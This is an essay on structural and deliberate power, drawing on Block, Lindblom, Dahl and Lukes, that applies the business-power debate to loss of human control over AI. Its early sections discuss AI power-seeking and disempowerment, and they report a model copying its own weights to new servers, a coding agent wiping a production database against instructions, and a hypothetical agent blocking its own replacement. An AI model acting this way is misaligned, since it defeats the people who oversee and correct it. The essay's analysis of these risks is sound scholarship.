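# Structural and deliberate power in AI-mediated economies

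## Power, intent and control: what has to be judged

Structural power is influence that comes from an actor's position in a system that others depend on, and it can work without the actor trying to use it. Deliberate power is influence that an actor uses on purpose to get a result, as in lobbying, threats or the seizure of an office. The contrast comes from an older debate about business and elected governments, in which Fred Block and Charles Lindblom argued that officials accommodate investors even when investors ask for nothing. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related question about how people might lose control of markets, companies and public agencies as these hand decisions to software. It could happen through the same kind of dependence, through somebody's plan, or through the software's own behavior.

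Suppose a finance ministry drafts a rule that every bank must employ loan officers with authority to overrule its credit-scoring software. No bank has objected, and most have not heard of the draft. But the minister's economists expect lenders to find the rule expensive and to invest in a neighbouring country instead. The minister, who has a budget to fund and an election in eighteen months, withdraws the draft.

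Power, in the broad sense, is the capacity to affect what others do or what happens to them. The banks had power here, since the ministry would have published its rule if less money had been at stake. Intent is narrower, because an actor intends a result only by acting in order to bring it about, either as an end or as a means to something else. Foreseeing a result or profiting from it is not enough. The banks profited from the withdrawal of the rule, and a well-informed banker might have predicted it. The minister intentionally gave up the rule to keep the investment, but nobody in this case set out to make the ministry yield.

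In a variant of this case, the head of a large bank mentions to the minister at a dinner that his board is reviewing where to expand. The ministry drops the rule out of the same fear as before, but the power is now deliberate because the banker used that fear on purpose. It still rests on the ministry's dependence, since the same remark from a bakery owner would have achieved nothing. Evidence of lobbying therefore doesn't rule out structural power. A bank's silence also does little to show that its power isn't deliberate, since the bank can choose to keep quiet when it knows the ministry will drop the rule anyway.

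AI safety researchers mostly avoid the question of whether software can intend anything in the way a minister does. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities such as deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. The same approach works for power-seeking, which means acting on a strategy, whether a human's or a machine's, that has gaining more power as its aim or its chosen means.

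### Three accounts of power

Most later accounts start from a definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1957. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, states it roughly as A having power over B to the extent that A can get B to do things that B would not otherwise do. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl applied the idea to New Haven, Connecticut, by following disputes over urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations and recording whose proposals went through. The definition does not mention intent, but Dahl's method introduces it, because a researcher who counts victories in open disputes will find power only where somebody wanted something and fought for it. Nobody fought over the loan-officer rule, so a study of the ministry using Dahl's method would credit the banks with no power.

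Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that this method misses issues that never reach a vote. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to raise a complaint at the next faculty meeting but stays silent for fear of seeming disloyal or standing alone. A chair can also arrange such a silence by leaving an item off the agenda. This is agenda control, which means shaping a decision by choosing which options come forward, or in what order, without casting a vote. But Bachrach and Baratz counted barriers to open dispute as power whether or not anyone creates them consciously, so their account does not require intent. The withdrawn rule fits this account well because it was dropped before the public could debate it.

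Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that people can also lose without having any grievance, when someone else's power has shaped what they want. He did not require intent either, only that the effect run against their interests. Lukes relied on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, waited until 1962. For much of that time the company did not need to campaign against controls, because its reputation was enough to keep people from raising the issue. This real case is about as close as the classic literature comes to the hypothetical one of the banks and the ministry.

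Lukes's account has two difficulties that matter for AI. First, an observer who claims that people would want something else if it were not for somebody's power has to know their real interests. These are easy enough to identify when the air is poisoned, but not when a rule concerns loan officers, since many borrowers may honestly prefer a fast answer from software. Second, Lukes held that calling something an exercise of power assumes that the holder could have acted differently. Where nobody could have, he called it structural determination. The banks are hard to classify under this strict definition, because one bank could have promised to stay in the country but could not have promised for the others, and the minister feared that all of them would leave. The term "structural power" is broader than Lukes would allow, since it includes influence that no single member of a group could have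 given up. Applying the term does not settle whether anyone is to blame.

Power over people does not always take something away from them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to call them disempowered. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that the ability to control people can amount to domination even if nobody exercises it. If that is right, a company or an AI system could dominate a public without issuing an order. Bales concentrates on power that AI systems actively exercise, because he thinks potential power follows fairly easily from the assumption that the systems are very capable and widespread.

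### Control over a system and control over a society

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, or a social system that runs on AI. People can lose control of one without losing control of the other. Every piece of credit-scoring software in a country might have a working off switch and follow its owner's instructions exactly, while the public has no practical means of changing how banks lend. A program could also escape its operators and leave the country much as it was. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

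Official definitions mostly concern AI systems. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". Possible origins it names include misalignment (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and human intent or values), deception, self-replication, resistance to changes of goal, and power-seeking. Every origin on the list is a trait or an act of a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that model providers must always assess this risk, along with those from weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code mentions democratic processes as something that harmful manipulation could undermine. Concentration of power and economic security are not among the four required risks, but are examples that providers draw on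 when they compile a list of further risks. A provider must therefore assess whether people can shut its model down and whether the model could manipulate voters, but has more discretion over whether to assess what happens to a parliament that comes to depend on it.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition of loss of control, in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and there is "no clear path to regaining control". It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the last condition of a loss-of-control scenario to "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording covers cases in which people know how to regain control but doing so would be ruinous. An electricity company, for example,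 might know exactly how to stop using AI to run its grid but be unable to bear the weeks of blackouts that would follow. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on this distinction between costly and impossible recovery. Its definition of impossible recovery does not require extinction, since humanity might survive in a marginal position that it cannot leave.

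Applying these definitions to past failures shows how much they differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, discuss a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the Code's wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the 2025 Report's wording, because people easily regained control. Anyone who reads that "loss of control has occurred" therefore needs to know which definition the writer is using.

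Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, using estimated economic damage as a proxy for both. They found 40 scenarios in a review of 130 works and judged 12 concrete enough to plot on a graph. They use three grades: "deviation", which is easy to contain; "bounded" loss, which can be contained at great cost; and "strict" loss, which means extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US national risk assessment. They exclude human disempowerment, citing its uncertain nature and their method. That is fair for a study of emergencies, but it limits wider use of the grades, because a scale of dollars would show no damage in a society that grew richer while its citizens lost their say.

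The distinction between active and passive loss of control comes closest to covering such a society. In active loss, according to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or making shutdown difficult. They may do so because somebody designed or instructed them to, or because of unintended misalignment. In passive loss, people stop exercising control without the systems undermining it. They delegate important decisions to software that is too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or they trust it and stop checking. Competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. The Report adds that passive loss has received particularly little study.

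The 2026 edition keeps the distinction but moves it to a footnote, which limits the chapter to active loss and points readers to a chapter on human autonomy for scenarios similar to passive loss. The evidence in that chapter is about individuals. In one clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. These findings make passive loss more believable because they show the habit of checking weakening, but they do not show that any institution or country has lost the ability to change course.

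Philosophers and risk analysts offer better definitions for a society. Bales separates incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to feed and house themselves and build a decent life, from disenfranchisement, in which humans lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The two need not occur together, since people can be disenfranchised while living comfortably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and realistic ways to restore it. Under this definition, people might still survive and prosper.

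### Four possible causes

People might lose control through structural pressures alone. Suppose each bank lets software decide on loans because banks that rely on human officers lose customers to faster rivals. After ten years, hardly anyone in the industry can assess a loan without the software, and when credit becomes scarce in one region, the finance ministry cannot find out why. Buying the software made sense to each bank, but no one wanted the result. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that something like this happens across the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people step by step, with no coordinated takeover.

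A human plan can produce the same loss of influence much faster. A head of government who expects civil servants to refuse an unlawful order could replace them with AI agents (AI systems that take actions over several steps with limited human input) and keep for himself the right to instruct them. Bales mentions this kind of route, in which a group uses AI to seize power and so disempowers everyone else. The AI systems in such a case are under perfect control, and the problem is who controls them. Under the Code's definition, nothing has gone wrong with the model, even though the public has lost a great deal of influence.

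A person could also deliberately give control away by instructing a sufficiently capable AI system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats this as intentional loss of control, and cites a founding figure of machine learning who has argued that people should not resist succession by AI. It is unclear how many others would act on such a view; the Report found only limited evidence.

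An AI system's own power-seeking is a third possible cause. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that selects actions by how well they serve its goal may seek them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this argument does not require the machine to be hostile or conscious. They also reject the inference that every capable system must seek power, since that depends on the system and its constraints. Bengio and colleagues report a small laboratory example in which researchers gave a model access to what they presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The model copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity. This is an example of power-seeking, but it did not lead to the feared result, since nobody lost any influence.

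Finally, the causes can combine. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may face pressure to cut back on safeguards, such as limits on what a system may do, when the safeguards are expensive or slow to build. For example, the electricity company might let an AI agent buy and switch power without approval because its competitors already do, and the agent might then use this authority to block its own replacement. The engineers would still be in charge if either the competitive pressure or the agent's strategy had been absent. Most cases are probably mixed, if only because anyone with a plan to gain power will use dependence that already exists.

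This scheme has no separate category for plain error. Stix and colleagues do treat malfunctions without misalignment as a distinct trigger for loss of control, and a software fault in a power grid can do enormous harm. But people's influence stays lost only if something prevents them from repairing the fault. Usually that is their dependence on the system, somebody's interest in leaving it broken, or the system's own resistance to repair.

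### The order of the questions

Someone who has to judge a case needs answers to four questions, and the order matters:

1. Is people's influence falling?
2. Through what mechanism?
3. Did anyone intend it?
4. Can people reverse it?

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that delegating to AI does not by itself establish disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone judging a case also has to say whose influence is at stake, and over what. In the ministry's case it is the voters' influence over bank lending, and voters might well have chosen the investment over the rule if the minister had asked them. A single withdrawn draft is weak evidence of disempowerment, and a long run of drafts that have wide public support but never reach consultation would be much stronger.

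We should judge mechanism before intent because many people want power they do not have. A company may want to run the finance ministry, for example, but have no means of doing so. To establish a mechanism, we have to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. Would the minister have published the rule if the economists had forecast no loss of investment? If she would have dropped it anyway because her party disliked it, then the banks had no power over this decision, even if they are rich and pleased with the result.

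Intent has to be judged separately for the investors, the officials and the software, since each may have aims that the others lack. The findings affect who is responsible and which remedy to choose. A law against threatening ministers, for instance, does nothing about ministers' fear if no one tried to cause it. Intent matters much less to how serious the loss is, because citizens who cannot get a rule on lending are no better off if nobody planned to prevent it.

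Reversibility is partly a matter of degree. The Code counts both permanent changes and persistent ones that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to undo among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. A decision may also be easier to reverse than the dependence behind it. The minister can easily reissue her draft next week, but unless the country has found other sources of investment, she will face the same forecast. And if the banks have dismissed their loan officers in the meantime, the rule will require staff they no longer have and may need years to train.

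## How investors can constrain a government without a plan

In the loan-officer case, a minister gave way to banks that had asked her for nothing. Marxist writers began to argue about such retreats in the late 1960s, because they affected what a socialist party could hope to achieve by winning an election. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Ralph Miliband found that most senior officials in the ministries, courts and armies of Western countries came from privileged families and shared the outlook of business owners. He described the state as an instrument that the owners could use. Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist in Paris, replied in the *New Left Review* that the state would serve capitalists whoever staffed it, because of its place in a capitalist society. He thought the presence of businessmen in government was a result of this, not the cause. Miliband retorted that this left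 officials with nothing to decide. The two were closer than the labels "instrumentalist" and "structuralist" suggest, since Miliband also wrote that governments of every party need the confidence of business. But Poulantzas said little about what would make a particular official shelve a particular bill.

### Revenue, support and the investors' veto

The American sociologist Fred Block offered an answer in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977, reprinted in Jacobin in 2020 with a new epilogue). Many Marxists had adopted a compromise called "relative autonomy", which held that the state is free enough to act against some capitalists, for example by controlling prices, in order to protect capitalism as a whole. Block saw a weakness in this view, because something must stop the state from abusing that freedom. If capitalists do, they must understand their common interests and be able to act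 together, which would make the state their tool after all.

He therefore dropped the assumption that capitalists know what keeps capitalism going, and described a division of labour instead. A manufacturer knows what a new tax will cost her company, but she doesn't need to know what keeps the whole society stable. State managers, Block's term for the politicians and officials who run the state, have to think about this more, because they lose their positions if political or economic order breaks down. Block then had to explain why state managers, whose job and outlook differ from those of investors, so regularly look after investors.

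Block argues that state managers depend on a reasonable level of economic activity, whatever they believe. A slump reduces tax revenue and makes it harder for the government to borrow. It also turns voters who face unemployment and shortages against the government, which may lose office and gets less done even if it survives. In a capitalist economy, the level of activity depends largely on private investors' decisions. Investors as a group therefore have a veto over policy, although they exercise it only through separate decisions about where to invest. Officials also have a reason to court investment before anyone asks them to. Block suggests, for instance, that they will tend to run a welfare programme in a way that keeps some industries supplied with cheap labour.

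A company deciding whether to build a factory looks at wages and the size of the market. It also judges the political climate, including whether taxes are likely to rise, whether workers are restive and how much government agencies interfere. Block uses "business confidence" to mean the sum of these judgements across a country, including those of foreign bankers and currency traders. Each investor is thinking about profit, not about what is good for capitalism, so confidence can fall in response to a reform that would leave most investors better off in ten years. It can also rise when a government restores order brutally. French business welcomed Louis Bonaparte's coup of 1851, although business owners lost political rights as a result. Block concluded that capitalism is especially vulnerable to authoritarian governments.

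He acknowledged that businesses lobby, fund campaigns and place their own people in government. These activities make officials less likely to consider policies hostile to business, but he compared them to the icing on a cake, because officials would still depend on investment without them. Block (1987), in *Revising State Theory*, supported this ranking with the record of left-wing parties in Europe. Several had governed with few capitalists in office and little business money, yet with few exceptions they avoided strong measures against capital and made significant concessions to business. The theory predicts this record, but moderate party leaders or voters would also explain it. Separating these explanations takes a formal model and data on what governments do when investment is at risk.

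### From an election victory to a currency crisis

Block's essay describes what happens when a left-of-centre party wins an election and attempts major reforms. He drew the sequence from several twentieth-century cases, including Salvador Allende's government in Chile (1970–1973). The trouble starts in the currency market right after the election. Traders expect the new government to raise employment and social spending, and they expect companies to protect their profits by raising prices. Because inflation lowers a currency's value abroad, they sell it before prices rise. Block thought the traders' expectations were reasonable, because such reforms tend to shift income from profits to workers, and businesses resist this.

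The government can now reassure investors, usually by promising orthodox policies and appointing people with conventional financial experience. Block mentions in his epilogue that even Nelson Mandela had to assure business that he would not pursue the radical reforms his party had long promised. If the government continues with its policies instead, inflation rises and the balance of trade worsens. Foreign and domestic investors move their capital out of the country, foreign lenders hold back, and the speculation turns into an acute monetary crisis.

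A government that still wants to carry out its programme has to protect the economy by controlling prices, imports and currency exchange. These controls threaten individual companies. A manufacturer may be unable to raise its prices or buy a foreign part, and its owner can no longer move their wealth out of a falling currency. Companies stop investing, unemployment rises, shops run short of essential goods, and the government's popularity collapses. The government could put people back to work by taking over private firms, but it promised its supporters a gradual transition and has not prepared them for a sudden one. So it abandons the reforms, loses its majority or falls to a military coup. In Block's account, the soldiers act on their own ideas about order and may later come into conflict with business.

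Block acknowledged that real cases usually include hostile newspapers and some plotting, but he claimed that conspiracies are "basically superfluous" because investors who follow their own narrow interests can paralyse the government without them. Chile is an awkward case for this claim because a US Senate committee reported in 1975 that the CIA had spent millions of dollars on covert action against Allende. When a plot and capital flight occur together, the government's fall does not show that either would have been enough alone. The sequence can also fail if the government has large enough currency reserves to wait out the speculators, or if voters blame the investors for the shortages.

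A run on a currency needs no organiser. A trader who expects others to sell also expects to lose money by waiting, and each sale gives the next trader more reason to sell. The government would face the same pressure even if every trader had voted for it.

### Why governments grow all the same

If investors dislike most new taxes and regulations, it is puzzling that states grew so much during the twentieth century. Block attributed this growth mainly to workers and state managers. Workers fought for public schools, a shorter working day and an end to child labour, and state managers had to decide how to respond. They did not want to frighten investors, but they also feared unrest and knew that their own powers would grow with the state. Some writers on the American left instead credited capitalists with seeing that reform would keep the peace, but Block thought this gave capitalists too much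 foresight.

Officials who decide to make concessions will therefore tend to choose those that offend investors least and enlarge their own powers most. They can then use the new programmes to help investment. If workers win more money for education, for example, officials may design the lessons to teach the skills and discipline that employers want. Block did not think this always worked. Governments may choose repression instead, and some concessions strain the economy for years because nobody finds a way to reconcile them with investment.

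The largest expansions of the government's role came during major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction, when investors' veto weakened. In a major war, the government controls the movement of capital across borders and keeps factories busy with military orders, so it has less to fear from private investors. Business leaders who disrupted the economy would also look unpatriotic. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so the threat to withhold it loses much of its force, and the public demands action.

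Franklin Roosevelt's presidency is Block's main example. A new Democratic president would ordinarily have chosen a treasury secretary from finance to calm the markets. In the depths of the Depression, Roosevelt could choose Henry Morgenthau, a friend and neighbour, and take the United States off the gold standard. That would normally have driven capital abroad, but investors in 1933 saw no safer country to move it to. His administration later introduced old-age pensions and protected the right to form unions. Block added that governments lose this freedom as the economy recovers, because investors again have something to withhold and popular pressure eases. Officials then give up some of the new powers and defend others.

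Block's exceptions help readers judge the theory because they specify when the veto should fail. A theory in which business always wins could not explain the New Deal or its timing.

### Lindblom and the automatic penalty

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, reached a similar conclusion in *Politics and Markets* (1977) without starting from Marx. He and Robert Dahl had helped to found pluralism, the theory that policy emerges from bargaining among many competing groups. Lindblom now argued that business was not just another group. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Hans Blokland explains that the argument begins with how much companies are free to decide. Consumers can refuse a product but cannot start production of a different one. Executives decide which technology a company uses, where it builds and how it organises work, because market prices do not settle these matters.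 Their decisions shape whole regions, but voters cannot remove the executives who make them.

Voters hold the government responsible for jobs and growth. In a market system, a government can forbid a company from acting but cannot order it to expand, so it has to offer inducements. Ministers therefore depend on the executives who come to see them, which is what Lindblom meant by the "privileged position of business". He left more room for negotiation than Block did. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business*, Lindblom thought governments should persuade business to give up part of its veto in return for infrastructure, favourable policies and legitimacy.

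In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Lindblom concentrated on what happens when a government does not offer businesses enough inducement to invest. A reform that lowers expected profits is penalised even if nobody notices an offence or decides to punish it. A manager who cancels an expansion after a tax rise may be thinking only about next year's accounts, but workers still lose the jobs and the governing party loses their votes. Lindblom argued that politicians leave many reforms alone because they can foresee this, and that the public may stop thinking of those reforms as possible.

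Blokland applies Lindblom's ideas to the car factory that Tesla opened in March 2022 in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people that had lost a million residents since reunification. Tesla planned to employ 12,000 people there at first. Officials had to arrange for the clearing of 300 hectares of forest and for roads, water and a relocated railway station. They also let construction go ahead on provisional permits. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, another state that had hoped for the factory, politicians argued over who was to blame for losing it. That dispute is good evidence for Lindblom, because it shows politicians answering for an investment that a company made elsewhere. Governments that court AI companies today face a similar risk. But Tesla also used deliberate power when it complained publicly about German planning law and told a court that the law was too slow for the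 climate. The company didn't get everything it wanted, since legal challenges and environmental reviews helped delay production by months.

The political scientist David Vogel objected that Lindblom made the position of business look too secure. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), he described how American companies lost a series of fights over pollution and consumer safety from the mid-1960s, then recovered their influence in the later 1970s. He argued that voters take companies for granted while the economy is doing well and become more protective of them when it falters. This seems to contradict Block, who expected a depression to weaken investors. Both can be right if the veto is strongest between a boom and a depression, when voters are worried but investors still have plenty to withdraw.

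### Whether a benefit can explain a policy

The philosopher Jon Elster objected to many Marxist explanations, notably in "Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory" (1982), on the grounds that showing a policy benefits capitalists does not explain why a government adopted it. Similarly, the fact that rain benefits umbrella sellers does not explain why it rains.

Elster accepted that a benefit can help to explain the practice that produces it, but only under strict conditions. The practice must benefit some group, the people who carry it on must not intend this benefit, and the group must not recognise where it comes from. The benefit must also feed back through the group in a way that keeps the practice going. Natural selection provides such a feedback loop in biology, since sharp eyesight helps an animal to survive and leave offspring that inherit it. Elster complained that social scientists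 often found a benefit and assumed the loop. Poulantzas's early argument is open to this criticism because he held that the state's function and the interests of the dominant class coincide "by reason of the system itself".

Block's account of the veto largely avoids the objection that it explains policy by its benefit to investors. A minister drops a bill because she expects it to lose her revenue and votes. Her expectation comes before the decision and causes it, while the benefit to investors is a by-product that doesn't explain her decision. The exceptions for war and depression support this reading. If states protected investors simply because capitalism needed it, the investors' ability to withhold money wouldn't matter, but Block predicts that it matters a great deal.

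Block's argument is weaker when he claims that governments also improve capitalism. He wrote that after a crisis officials keep the reforms that are most beneficial for capitalism and drop the more questionable ones, yet he also wrote that officials have no special knowledge of what capitalism needs. Officials might keep a useful reform because it raises growth, which brings revenue and votes. But they would have to know which of many reforms had raised growth, and economists may still disagree about that decades later. Officials also keep programmes because voters like them or because a ministry's budget depends on them, whatever the effect on investment.

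Block conceded much of this in 1987. He wrote that readers could easily take the essay to mean that some mechanism always selects what capitalism needs in the long run, which he had not intended. He called his theory a first approximation that needs details of parties, institutions and ideas to explain any particular policy. He also insisted, against Poulantzas, that structures act only through individuals, and that we have to explain why individuals keep them going. With these corrections, the theory supports a claim about pressure on officials, but not the claim that governments reliably find the policies that suit investors best.

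### Power or luck

Even if investors get their way without trying, it may be wrong to call this power. The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck in "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980). *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his definitions: luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying increases that probability. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of getting the rule it wants if it does nothing and a 95% chance if it lobbies. Its luck is 0.90 and its decisiveness only 0.05. Its power also depends on how it would fare against people with other preferences. If lobbying would raise its chance from 20% to 80% under a hostile minister, the bank has a good deal of power that it seldom needs. If lobbying would raise it only from 20% to 25%, the bank has little power and is mostly lucky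 to have a sympathetic minister.

Keith Dowding developed this idea in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991). He said that people who get what they want because of their place in society, without having to act, enjoy "systematic luck". He counted capitalists among them, since elections discourage governments from attempting a move to socialism. Capitalists may have power as well, but he thought we could establish this only by asking whether they could respond if somebody challenged their interests. He defined social power as the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. By that definition, the banks in the loan-officer case were lucky, and only the banker who spoke to the minister at dinner exercised power. Dowding wanted to avoid the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. In the steel town of Gary, for example,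 residents could reasonably fear that clean-air rules would cost them jobs. National pollution controls would have removed that fear, so he saw their difficulty as a collective action problem.

This is a useful warning, but the definition produces odd results. A bank counts as lucky if the minister already knows it will move abroad, but as powerful if she does not know and the bank tells her in order to change her mind, although its ability to move and the minister's loss are the same in both cases. Barry (2003), in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, argued that only arbitrary limits on the concept of power could exclude the collective power of capitalists over governments. He pointed out that Dowding accepted voters' collective power over governments. Like investors, voters do not need to coordinate, and most of them are not trying to change a minister's incentives when they vote, so it is hard to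 see why their separate votes should count as power if separate investments do not.

Lukes and Haglund also objected that explaining an outcome by "luck" ends the explanation too early. If the same group wins a lottery year after year, we want to know who wrote the rules. They compared the Scandinavian countries with others and argued that political choices affect how much power capitalists have, even though every capitalist state needs investment. In the United States, weak legal protection makes it harder for workers to form unions. If employers helped keep that protection weak, part of their present luck came from earlier uses of power.

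Hindmoor and McGeechan (2013) raise a reply of this kind in the subtitle of *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power*, which asks whether business is lucky "all the way down" or is "trying hard to get what it wants without trying". On the second view, companies work to create or preserve the conditions in which governments will later favour them unprompted. Block's later work describes American companies doing this in the 1970s. They feared that economic trouble would lead to more government planning, so they paid for advertisements, newspaper columns and hundreds of studies that blamed government for the trouble. This campaign also counts against Block's claim that deliberate action is unnecessary. The companies evidently did not trust the automatic penalty to protect them, perhaps because its political effect depends on whom voters blame for a slump.

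Dowding's distinction is still useful because it directs attention to what would happen if ministers stopped being afraid. Investors who could then do nothing would have owed their success to the ministers' preferences, but those who could still move their money would keep much of their influence. The title of Dowding's later reply to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, suggests a sensible way to apply the two labels. A single small bank may be merely lucky, since it benefits from the minister's forecast while contributing almost nothing to it, whereas the banks together are powerful because they could make the forecast come true.

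Bell and Hindmoor (2024) interviewed corporate lobbyists in Australia for *Business politics is usually about attempts to exert influence rather than power*. Using Dowding's distinction between persuasion and threats, they found that the lobbyists mostly offered information and sought quiet agreement. They argued that companies usually turned to power only when persuasion had failed. The lobbyists were describing their own work, so their accounts call for some caution. Bell and Hindmoor also allow that a company's perceived ability to use structural power may make its persuasion more effective. A polite meeting with a minister is therefore weak evidence that she felt free to refuse. Better evidence would come from comparing her response with the one she gives to a company that makes the same argument but has no investment to withdraw.

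## Do governments depend on investors? The model and the evidence

Block and Lindblom argued that governments need private investment and so have to look after the people who provide it. But a government could perhaps keep companies building factories while leaving their owners with much less to spend on themselves. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, built a formal model to see whether this is possible. They were testing structural dependence, their name for the claim, made by both Marxist and neoclassical theorists, that every government under capitalism must respect the essential interests of people who own productive wealth.

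### A tax that leaves the return alone

In the model, owners of capital choose how much of their profit to reinvest and how much to spend. Wage earners press for higher wages, and the government sets taxes and transfers (payments such as pensions and family benefits). Nobody can order the owners to invest, and they invest only as long as the return makes up for the spending they give up today.

An ordinary tax on profits lowers that return, so owners invest less, and a government that wants growth has to keep the tax low. But this result depends on the kind of tax. If owners may deduct whatever they reinvest, the tax falls only on the profits they take out to spend. Suppose a company earns 200, and its owners reinvest 100 and spend the other 100. A 40% tax with this deduction leaves the owners 60 to spend and gives the government 40, which it can transfer to wage earners.

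The owners are now poorer, but they have as much reason to reinvest as before. An investment of 100 might return 110 a year later, a gain of 10%. An owner who makes this investment under the 40% tax saves 40 on her tax bill, so it costs her 60. A year later she pays 44 of the 110 in tax and keeps 66, which is still a gain of 10% on her 60. In effect, the government puts up 40% of the money and collects 40% of the proceeds. At a tax rate of 80%, she would turn 20 into 22, again a gain of 10%.

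Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the theory is false in this static sense because, with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. The model doesn't show that a real government has the votes for such taxes or the staff to collect them. Officials would have to distinguish investment from consumption, which is hard for purchases such as a company jet, and stop owners from reporting their profits in another country. Still, if investors can veto only taxes that lower the return on new investment, governments have more room to redistribute than Block suggested.

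### When investors expect the tax

The difficulty arises before the tax takes effect. Suppose a party leads in the polls after promising the tax. An owner who invests 100 today can't deduct it, because there is no tax yet, so the investment costs her the full 100. By the time it pays 110, the tax is in force and leaves her 66. She loses 34% on a project that would have earned 10% if either the old law or the new one had applied throughout. She would do better to spend the money on consumption now, or wait to invest until the deduction is available.

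Even a one-in-four chance of the tax reduces her expected receipt to 99, so the project loses money on average. A tax of only 10% would have the same effect if she were certain of it. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore conceded that the state may be dependent in a dynamic sense, because policies that would do no harm once in place reduce investment while investors expect them.

This supports the part of Block's account in which the trouble starts right after an election, before the new government has passed anything. It also suggests that the problem is temporary. Investment should recover if the government survives the waiting period, although one with a small majority and a falling currency may not. The government could shorten the wait by passing the tax in its first week. It could also promise that anyone who invests in the meantime may claim the deduction later. The owner in the example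 would then get 40 back when the tax began and end up with 106. But she has to believe the promise, and a government that frightens investors will find it hard to persuade them.

Expectations can also raise investment. If the deductible tax is already in force and investors expect the next government to abolish it, they can put in 60 and hope to keep 110. Investment might then boom under a government that most investors want defeated. High investment is therefore a poor measure of what investors think of the government in office.

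### Taxes and investment in 16 democracies

Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 affluent democracies between 1965 and 1984. He found that low rates of business investment went together with reductions in the tax burden on companies, as the theory predicts, though the reductions were larger in some periods than in others.

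A study of this kind may understate structural power. A minister who drops a tax bill because she fears for investment may prevent the fall in investment, so the figures show no change in either investment or the tax. The data include governments that responded to a fall but not those that avoided one. On the other hand, some of the tax cuts may have had little to do with fear of investors. A finance ministry that believes in cutting taxes during a slump will do so even if no investor is thinking of leaving.

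The same doubt applies to the large cuts that rich countries made in their top corporate tax rates during the 1980s and 1990s. Ganghof, a political scientist who studies income taxation, reports that many social scientists doubt the common explanation that governments were competing for capital that had become easier to move, partly because the cuts did not generally reduce income tax revenue. They point instead to parties, domestic institutions and changing ideas about taxation. Many governments also reduced tax breaks for investment while they cut the headline rate. This fits poorly with a simple account of investors' power, because Przeworski and Wallerstein's model implies that tax breaks for new investment are what keep investors investing.

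### Why business often loses

David Vogel thought that Lindblom had exaggerated from the start. In *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987), he argued that investment decisions matter less to the economy than Lindblom supposed, that politicians have more ways of influencing them, and that executives are not special in needing inducements to do their jobs. He accepted that companies have considerable political power, but thought political scientists could explain it in the same way as the power of any other interest group. Such groups win some fights and lose others, as American companies did over pollution and consumer safety.

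Vogel is right that ministers depend on other people too. A health minister who cannot recruit nurses will have to raise their pay, whether or not they go on strike. But structural power is still real if many groups have it. On investment, Vogel cited a report in *The Economist* that businesses with 20 or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. This is a stronger objection to Lindblom than to Block, because it makes the executives of large corporations look less important, but the owners of small businesses can lose confidence as well.

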